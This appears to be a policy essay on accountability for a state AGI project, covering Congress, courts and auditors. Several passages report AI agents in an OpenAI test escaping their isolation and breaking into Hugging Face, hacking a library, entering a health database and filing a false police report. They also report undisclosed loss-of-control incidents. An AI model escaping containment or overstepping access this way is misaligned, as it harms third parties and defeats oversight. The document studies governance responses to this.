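In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt that developing an atomic bomb would cost $400 million. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes his warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush also feared that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. He wanted money that the president could spend as he saw fit. The project eventually cost about $2 billion, and few members of Congress were in a position to question the increase.

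At first the army funded the project with money Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, more than the army could find this way. Roosevelt therefore had party leaders briefed, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall met three House leaders on 18 February 1944, and Stimson and Bush met four senators in June, bringing the number briefed to seven of the 531 members of Congress.

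The seven agreed to get the money through without revealing its purpose, under a budget line called "Expediting Production". Catie Edmondson, the New York Times reporter who traced the vote, says in Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that "seven or eight" knew. The sum was $800 million, according to the interview. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of what the bill contained.

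The briefings provided only narrow accountability. The congressional leaders heard what the project had cost, what it still needed and how destructive the weapon might be, and they could have refused the money. But they had promised silence, so they could not check what they heard with outside experts or colleagues. Officials telephoned one senator an hour beforehand and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going. The leaders also helped to hide the spending, which cost them their distance from the decision. Grant and Keohane argue that such distance helps voters to judge their representatives.

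Members of Congress outside this group were told much less. In June 1943 a Senate committee on defence spending, chaired by Harry Truman, began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, the future site of one of the project's main plants. Stimson asked Truman to leave the site alone. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, he agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. Truman had in effect agreed to wait for an explanation and hold Stimson accountable later. When his committee later decided to visit the site anyway, the War Department refused to allow it.

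Historians disagree about how much Truman worked out for himself. According to the Department of Energy, he was unaware of the project until Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, while Wellerstein writes that he had some idea of its goal and even leaked it to a constituent. Stimson and the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, did not brief him fully until he had been president for 13 days.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off, though officials had talked him out of visiting the project's Tennessee site in late 1943. By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people and the War Department needed more money, so Under Secretary Robert Patterson appeared before a House subcommittee in closed session. In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) reported that he had told the subcommittee the project had spent $1.2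 billion so far and had declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee raised no objection.

Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met Engel and two other congressmen, and reproached Engel for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer. He told the three that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but vouched for it by naming Bush, "others of the highest qualifications" and the companies doing the work. Patterson then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of costs, which Patterson thought would satisfy him for the time being. Engel dropped his objections in return for the promise of a visit. In May 1945 he and four other members spent two days at the Tennessee site and came back convinced that the money had been well spent.

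Secrecy from Congress had a real purpose, and if Wellerstein is right about Truman's leak, the fear of indiscretion had some basis. The project's leaders found no sign of German espionage, but the secrecy rules did not keep Soviet agents out. By February 1943, American counterintelligence knew that the Soviet Union was getting information about the project's Berkeley laboratory, a year before the Speaker of the House heard about the bomb.

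A peacetime AGI project would probably face more questions than the Manhattan Project did. In 1944 the press worked under wartime censorship, and most members of Congress were used to voting for things they could not ask about. Congress has since set up permanent intelligence committees. Still, the Federation of American Scientists, in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), regards the Manhattan Project as the template for later secret programmes, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress. Under current law, the president must approve each covert action (a secret operation abroad that the government does not acknowledge) in writing and report it to the intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the report to eight congressional leaders, about as many members of Congress as knew of the bomb in 1944.

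### Deeks's double black box

Patterson could not explain the Manhattan Project because nobody had told him enough. An official in charge of a secret AI system might know everything the government knows and still be unable to explain what the system did. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this problem the "double black box" in a 2025 book of that name. The outer box is classification, which keeps the public and most of Congress from seeing national security decisions. The inner box is the AI itself, whose internal workings even its programmers generally cannot follow.

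*Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from Deeks's book, describes how the people who normally check the executive can struggle to understand the AI it uses. A government lawyer reviewing an operation may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train the software, or which factors influenced its output. Officials have had trouble even with simpler tools. The office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misinformed the court that supervises them. Officials at various levels of seniority freely admitted to the staff of a national commission on AI that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

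Deeks expects the result to be "double unaccountability". Outsiders already struggle to learn which agency carried out a secret strike, and identifying who is responsible will be even harder when an algorithm contributed to a mistake. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, explains that members of Congress may not know that AI played a part in a failure or an intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

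Her main remedy is a statute on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law. In a March 2026 lecture, reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), she suggested requiring the president to approve such uses personally. This would make it harder for a president to say that someone lower down made the decision. The book also proposes regular reports to Congress, notice of certain AI decisions along the lines of the War Powers Resolution, and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control.

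Other proposals are meant to give overseers more expertise. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff, so that members would not depend entirely on the agencies to explain the technology. She wants the executive branch to set up its own review of high-risk tools across departments, as the Obama and Biden administrations did for targeted killings. She also looks to allies, state governments and technology companies for oversight, because they sometimes have access to secret information and have something the government needs.

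Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, welcomes more reporting but doubts that the covert action model fits. That model covers separate, identifiable operations, whereas an AI system supporting commanders may run all day in the background. Congress would have to decide which of the system's outputs should be reported, and members may lack the expertise to evaluate the reports.

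This objection has less force against a state AGI project than against the battlefield tools Patel has in mind. Such a project would make a few large decisions that a statute could name, such as starting a training run above a certain size or handing a model to another agency. The president could sign each one, and a committee could examine it. Patel's objection does apply to internal testing, which goes on constantly. OpenAI's staff made the decision that mattered when they let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, but nobody would have thought it important enough for a president's signature.

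### How politicians reach a private lab

Voters did not delegate power to the leaders of a private lab, so politicians cannot dismiss them. Congress also cannot cut a lab's budget, apart from any federal contracts the lab holds. It can invite executives to a hearing, compel testimony and documents by subpoena, or pass a law. A hearing can embarrass an executive at most. Defying a subpoena can lead to contempt proceedings, but issuing one normally requires the support of a committee's majority. A law is the hardest of these to obtain, but only a law can create a lasting duty to report and a regulator to enforce it.

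A subpoena may work better against a company than against a state project. The Justice Department, which prosecutes contempt of Congress, has long declined to charge officials who withhold documents because the president has claimed executive privilege. A company has no such privilege, and although it can plead trade secrets, Congress can hear those in private. A determined committee might learn more about OpenAI's testing than about the same tests in a government laboratory, if it knew what to ask for.

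Congress made little visible use of these advantages after the break-in at Hugging Face. Members requested records from OpenAI, but the company was not obliged to reply. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning. The president established the year's main federal step on new models, June's voluntary review procedure, by executive order, and a later president could withdraw it without Congress's approval. Deeks had predicted in March that Congress would keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forced something larger, and the break-in evidently did not do so.

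The executive branch has been far more forceful, especially with Anthropic. In each of the two disputes below, a federal department took action that seriously hurt the company. Whether this was accountability or only control depends on who had to give reasons and to whom.

### The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the two sides later disputed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally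 declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Until Anthropic refused to change its terms, Hegseth was bargaining with it as a customer would with a supplier. Anthropic had publicly explained why it wanted the limits, but an explanation would not have met his demand for new terms. The declaration in March, by contrast, used state power that an ordinary customer does not have. In the chain of delegation, the president was the forum directly above Hegseth. President Trump had joined Hegseth in accusing Anthropic of endangering national security, so he was hardly a neutral judge of Hegseth's reasons.

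The department did have to give reasons in court. Anthropic sued in two places because the department had relied on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. In her view the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its "arrogance" in criticising it (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to tell other agencies to cut ties with the company or to bar military contractors from unrelated business with it (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

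On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the judges found the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Anthropic denies this. On 13 October it asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

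The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute began as an exercise of control and became one of accountability when judges made the department defend itself. The September majority then handed much of the question back to politics, holding that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters chose the president and nobody chose Amodei to set limits on the armed forces. But the argument depends on Congress being willing to question a secretary's political judgement about autonomous weapons. Congress could also settle the matter by writing the limits into law.

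The dispute also tests Deeks's hope that technology companies will restrain the executive. Patel had doubted that they would try, given how eagerly they promote AI for national security. Anthropic did try, and the department excluded it. Within hours of the government's action, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. One company's refusal is a weak check when another company can replace it. The check would be even weaker in a state project, because the engineers would work for the government or for a contractor that could lose the work by refusing.

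### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5 in early June 2026. Three days later, on 12 June, the US government cited national security and ordered the company to cut off every foreign citizen from the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to John (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls*.

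Researchers at Amazon raised the alarm after finding a way to make the model identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that similar requests worked on less powerful models, including those of its competitors. If that was true, restricting Anthropic alone did little for security, and a forum that had to justify its decision would have needed to respond to Anthropic's argument.

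The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access began to return the next day. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that Anthropic had worked with regulators and added a new classifier, a filter that blocks attempts to get such code. The company did answer to the government to the extent that it had to respond to a complaint about its product and got the product back after making changes. But the government issued the order before discussing it with Anthropic, and there was no published standard for what would be enough.

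Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote on 1 July that the government still had not told the company why it had imposed the controls. Officials may have had good reasons that they could not publish. Even so, this was closer to control without accountability than the dispute with the Department of War, where judges at least obtained the government's reasons and tested them. A committee of Congress could have called the commerce secretary and heard the evidence in closed session, but the foreign customers and employees named in the order had no representative in Congress to ask for this.

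## Legal accountability: courts and lawsuits

A committee of Congress chooses what to investigate, whereas a court has to rule on any valid claim that somebody files. Courts are therefore the most promising forum for people with little political influence. Whether a court is a real forum for a particular developer depends on four questions:

1. Who may sue? A claimant usually needs to have suffered a loss, unless the law lets an official sue for the public.
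2. Under what standard? The claimant has to name a legal duty that the developer broke.
3. Can a judge hear the case? Immunity or secrecy may end it before anyone examines the facts.
4. What remedy follows? A court may award compensation, impose a penalty or order the developer to change its conduct.

The answers for the break-in at Hugging Face would differ greatly between OpenAI and a state project whose agents had done the same thing.

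### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, over the break-in. He relied on two general laws much older than modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance protects rights that a whole community shares. Both allow the attorney general to sue on the public's behalf, so Bonta does not have to show that the state itself lost anything.

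Bonta's case, set out in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, is partly about deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but Bonta alleges that it broke its own internal policies and ignored signs that agents had escaped. The deception claim looks easier to prove than the rest of the case, because a judge can compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct without deciding how safe such a test should be.

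The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". American courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes despite knowing it was poisonous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers. Both cases concerned products, whereas Bonta is complaining about an activity that harms outsiders while it goes on, which is closer to the traditional nuisance of a factory that pollutes its neighbours' air.

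No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair political complaint, but it is a weak legal defence, since an entire industry can be careless.

A trial could also examine the conduct that METR had agreed to leave aside. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert led the company to its own agents. Bonta, however, says OpenAI claims it learnt of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Sworn testimony could settle which account is right and what managers knew in May and June. During Bonta's investigation, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had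 publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta still accuses the company of obstruction, because it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

The penalties Bonta seeks could be small. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, about what OpenAI spent on free computing credits for METR's inquiry. Counting every person misled could produce a far larger total. The orders Bonta wants would matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. They would require the company to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger and give up any profits from those practices.

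### The suit to halt frontier development

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Unlike an attorney general, a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. In 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, California's supreme court ruled that diverting resources can count as such a loss, as long as the organisation did not spend them merely on preparing its lawsuit. The nonprofits therefore have a respectable argument that they are entitled to sue.

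The plaintiffs will probably find it harder to justify the order they want. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes real incidents in which agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But these incidents are evidence about particular tests and models, and the order would cover models that do not exist yet, at companies with different records. California judges can also decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would draw them into complex economic policy that belongs with the legislature, and an order stopping most of an industry would be an obvious case.

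Other claimants have asked for less. Florida's attorney general has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A court could appoint an overseer and check whether OpenAI co-operated. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, but a judge would probably struggle to decide when OpenAI had met that condition.

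Individuals can sue a private lab too. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of selling a defective product and failing to warn of its dangers. It also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Bonta sued only the two organisations, along with 100 unidentified defendants he can name later, so his suit follows what Bovens calls the corporate strategy.

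### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York have set duties specifically for frontier developers. The duties in the table come from two law firms' summaries, Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The revenue threshold and penalties come from a third, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

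| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish reports on models; send the state summaries of internal assessments of catastrophic risk; report critical safety incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; file disclosures; report safety incidents |
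| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek the penalty | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

A company can break the law before it has injured anyone, which is unusual in a lawsuit. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that a company violates California's law if it withholds a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. However, the company writes that framework itself, and vaguer wording makes a breach harder to prove.

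SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. While the bill was in the legislature, lawmakers narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents at Hugging Face injured nobody, which helps explain why a state official said in August that the hack did not meet the threshold. The heading of Bonta's complaint cites the two older laws but not SB 53, which California had passed for companies like OpenAI.

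Victims and the public have little part in enforcing SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Employees have more recourse, because whistleblowers can sue a company that violates their rights.

The federal government has tried to displace laws of this kind. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to win in court. Congress could override the states directly. When a proposal to do so appeared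 in the annual defence bill, 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill without the proposal. The Democrats who won control of Congress in November 2026 want to regulate AI. A federal statute could go further than the two states have, or it could replace their laws with something weaker.

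### Suing the government for negligence

Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. This rule, called sovereign immunity, would protect a state project from almost every claim described so far. Congress gave limited consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people seek compensation for the negligence of federal employees where a private person would be liable under state law.

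If a state project's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company would first have to find out who was responsible. In the actual case, the public learnt this in July 2026 only because OpenAI disclosed it. Officials running a classified project might choose to say nothing, or be ordered to. If Hugging Face did find out, it would normally have two years to file a claim with the responsible agency under the Federal Tort Claims Act. It could sue if the agency denied the claim or failed to decide it within six months. A judge would hear the case without a jury and could award compensation but not punitive damages. The judge could not use the Act to order the project to change how it tests its models.

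The claim would then face an exception for "discretionary" decisions. The Supreme Court applied it in 1953 to an explosion at Texas City, where a ship loaded with fertiliser had exploded in 1947 and killed more than 500 people. The fertiliser came from a government programme to feed occupied countries after the war. The trial judge had found the government negligent, but the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that decisions about how to make, bag and ship the fertiliser were part of planning the programme, so the Act gave the victims no claim. Congress later compensated them through a special law.

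Courts now apply the exception in two steps. They first ask whether a statute, regulation or binding policy specified exactly what the employee had to do. If it did, the employee had no choice to make and the exception does not apply. If it left room for judgement, courts then ask whether the decision was of a kind that could involve social, economic or political policy. The exception protects such decisions even when officials made them badly.

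Much would therefore depend on the project's own safety rules. If the rules required staff to halt any test in which agents had bypassed their isolation, and staff let one continue, as OpenAI's did after the alert of 27 June, Hugging Face would have a good argument that the exception did not apply. If the rules required staff to weigh the danger against the value of the test, the government would probably win. The earlier decision to run the test without some safeguards would be even harder to challenge, because it involves weighing safety against learning what the models can do. The exception gives managers a reason to keep safety rules loose, although strict rules would make accidents less likely.

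### How a national security claim fails before the merits

A claim that survived the exception could still fail because of secrecy. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a case if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether to accept it. Usually the lawsuit continues without the evidence, but sometimes the judge dismisses the lawsuit.

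In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, for example, five men alleged that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had secretly flown them to places where interrogators tortured them. In 2007 they sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, for planning the flights. The government was not a defendant, but it joined the case before Jeppesen had answered the complaint and asked for dismissal. A district judge dismissed the case, but three appeal judges revived it. In September 2010 a larger panel of the federal appeals court that covers California ended it by six votes to five.

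None of these judges decided whether the men had told the truth or whether Jeppesen had known what the flights were for. The majority accepted that the men might be able to make their case from public evidence alone, but it saw no way for Jeppesen to defend itself without an unacceptable risk of revealing secrets. The dissenting judges would have let the case proceed, with the trial judge ruling on the privilege as each piece of evidence came up. The majority suggested that the executive could still pay reparations or that Congress could investigate, though both had already failed to help the men.

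Hugging Face would be in a stronger position than the five men because it would have records of the attack on its own servers. It might be able to prove the damage without classified documents. But to show that the agents belonged to the project, it would need a public admission or a leak that a court was willing to consider. It would also need the project's rulebook to get past the discretionary exception, and the government could make that much harder by claiming that the rulebook was secret.

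The privilege protects information regardless of who owns the organisation that holds it. Jeppesen was a private company, and the government could also claim the privilege over a private lab's classified work. OpenAI's July test was its own research, which is an important reason Bonta can expect a court to examine it.

### Who could sue over the same harm

Advocacy groups would have a harder time suing a state project than suing the companies. A suit against the federal government normally has to go to federal court, where a claimant needs standing, meaning a concrete injury, already suffered or imminent, that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that medical associations opposed to abortion could not challenge the approval of an abortion pill merely because they had spent money opposing it. Public Citizen's main argument for its right to sue in California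 would therefore probably fail against a state project.

| Claimant | Against OpenAI | Against a state project |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Could sue for negligence if it can prove carelessness and a loss | Could claim compensation once it knew who had attacked it, but discretion or secrecy might end the case |
| California's attorney general | Has sued for penalties and court orders | Could claim only for damage to the state's own property |
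| Advocacy groups | Have sued for a halt to development | Would probably lack standing |
| The owner of a database in Australia | Could sue in an American court, or possibly at home | Could not use the Tort Claims Act, which excludes injuries suffered abroad |

The entries on the state project are inferred from current law, which Congress could change in the statute creating the project. California regulation would not fill gaps in federal accountability, because California cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. Its SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk.

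A contractor would be easier to sue than the agency that hired it. The Tort Claims Act does not cover contractors' negligence, so a victim could sue the company in an ordinary court. The company could defend itself by showing that the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, that its work met them, and that it had warned the government of any dangers that only the company knew about. Courts developed this defence for military equipment, and it is unclear how it would apply to a model whose behaviour nobody specified in advance. If the case depended on classified work, the government could also intervene, as it did for Jeppesen.

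Some laws bind only the government. The Constitution would let people challenge a state project for unlawfully searching their private data or punishing them for criticism, claims they could not normally bring against a company. The Administrative Procedure Act would also let anyone injured by a final decision of the project's agency ask a federal court to set the decision aside as arbitrary or unlawful, but not to award damages.

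### Harm that has not happened yet

Courts work best when an identifiable party has already suffered harm. They can establish what happened, decide who was at fault and make the loser pay. OpenAI's conduct before the break-in shows the limits of this. When its staff let the test continue on 27 June, the danger already existed, but Hugging Face had suffered no damage and knew of no threat, so it could hardly have gone to court. Two weeks later it had a possible claim, but a court could no longer prevent the attack.

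The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. The nonprofits point out that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock market listing, warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that would go bankrupt over a $100 billion accident has no further financial reason to prevent one ten times as large. A state project could pay more, but with taxpayers' money, so the officials who took the risk might lose nothing.

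A court can sometimes forbid conduct because it is likely to cause harm. Bonta and the nonprofits are asking for such an order, using past incidents as evidence of future danger. Their argument is strongest for a repeat of a past incident, such as agents escaping from a test, and weakest for the loss of control over a much more capable model, which would be far worse but has no precedent for a judge to examine.

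Lawsuits can also discourage caution. In September 2026, claimants accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Subscribers can point to a fee and a delayed product, but anyone the delay saved from a fatal accident will never know it and so cannot defend the delay in court.

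## Administrative accountability: auditors, inspectors and regulators

Auditors, inspectors and regulators don't have to wait for an injured party, and many examine organisations on a fixed schedule even when no one suspects a fault. An inspector with a right to OpenAI's records could have read the alert of 27 June and asked why the test was still running, two weeks before Hugging Face had grounds to sue.

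Most auditors, inspectors and regulators cannot enforce what they recommend, which is why Bovens calls the relation diagonal. He also describes it as accountability "in the shadow of hierarchy". An agency head who follows an auditor's advice does so largely because she expects ignoring it to cause trouble with the legislature. If the legislature loses interest, even an accurate report has little effect. Some regulators, however, can impose fines or ban a product themselves.

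Three checks help to show how much a particular body is worth:

1. **Access.** Can it obtain records and question staff without the developer's permission?
2. **Independence.** Can the people it examines, or their superiors, dismiss its leaders?
3. **Action.** Can it impose consequences itself and, if not, does anyone else have the power and a reason to do so?

METR depended on OpenAI's invitation and had nobody who was obliged to act on its report, so it passed none of these checks completely.

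### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

A state project would probably come under at least two existing watchdogs. Each large federal department has an inspector general, who audits and investigates it from within. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch on behalf of Congress.

Inspectors general have a legal right to their department's records and can subpoena documents from its contractors. If the events of June and July 2026 had happened in a state project, an inspector general could have started by examining the on-call staff's advice to continue the test, without first agreeing a list of questions with the project. Secrecy would hinder an inspector general less than it hinders a court. Judges approved the FBI's secret applications to wiretap a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign after seeing only what the FBI chose to show them.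 In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

In a military project, the secretary of defense can stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect certain national security interests, but must give Congress the reasons. Inspectors general also cannot order a department to halt a test. They report to the department's head and to Congress, and either may decide not to act.

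The GAO is more independent of the president. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. But the GAO has weaker access to records. It can sue an agency for them, except those about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and a president might designate much of an AGI project this way. The GAO also cannot enforce the law or give orders, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions.

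Both bodies would need new expertise. METR's investigators had to use AI agents to read the transcripts of OpenAI's test, and an office of accountants and lawyers would find such material even harder to read.

### The Pentagon's nine failed audits

The Defense Department's accounts show how long an agency can keep failing audits. *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes three decades of attempts to put them in order. The first full audit, for fiscal year 2018, produced 2,595 findings and identified 20 material weaknesses, which are flaws serious enough for a large error to go unnoticed. In 2025 there were 26 material weaknesses. The department is the only one of the 24 large agencies covered by the same audit law that has never received a clean opinion.

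The Department of War Office of Inspector General (2026) gave no opinion on the department's 2025 accounts because the department could not supply enough reliable evidence to show whether they were right. This counts as a failed audit, but it is not a finding of fraud. The accounts covered $4.65 trillion in assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The department failed its audit for the ninth straight time on 16 November 2026. By then 14 of its 25 separately audited units had passed, up from 11 a year earlier, and those 14 held 56% of its assets, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026).

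The audits have been useful even without a clean result. The Navy found $4.3 billion of untracked equipment and supplies, which it could then use. The main problem has been weak consequences rather than access, since the auditors got in every year and published an unwelcome conclusion each time. Congress has ordered the department to obtain a clean opinion by the end of 2028, and a unit that avoids an independent audit can lose 1.5% of certain unspent funds. But it is hard to punish the armed forces for bad bookkeeping by withholding money they need to fight. For the 2027 fiscal year, the president asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for the department, 44% more than the year before. Congress might be just as reluctant to cut funding for an AGI project it considered essential to national security.

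The Pentagon now plans to meet the 2028 target by testing large samples of transactions by hand, with help from AI tools, and concentrating on the biggest items in the accounts. Khan warns that under this plan the department would not prioritize repairing its internal controls for at least two years, so it could pass the audit and still lack reliable figures for everyday decisions. An AI developer could similarly prepare a model carefully for an official safety test while leaving its own monitoring unrepaired. A financial audit also covers only finances, so a state project could account for every dollar it spent on a test that should never have taken place.

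### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two cabinet departments, according to AccessWDUN (2025). Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal. Eight of them sued, including Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general.

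Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that the president had almost undoubtedly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she reasoned that he could notify Congress and lawfully remove them again 30 days later. She called the failure to notify Congress "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on a related case, and in July 2026 the two sides were preparing to ask her for a judgment without a trial.

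A president can therefore ignore the notice rule with little consequence. The rule exists mainly to give Congress time to object, and the lawsuit could not restore the month that Congress lost. But the dismissals did not stop the offices from reporting problems. The Pentagon's auditors declined to give an opinion on the 2025 accounts, as they had on earlier accounts before Storch left. It is harder to know whether an acting inspector general would have opened a politically dangerous inquiry, because there is no record of inquiries that were never opened.

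### Presidential power after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The related case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, the president could dismiss her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held six to three that this protection was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it. Making binding rules, judging cases within an agency and suing on the government's behalf all count as executive power.

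The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Federal Reserve's governors are the one clear exception. On the same day, the Court upheld their protection, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could not claim.

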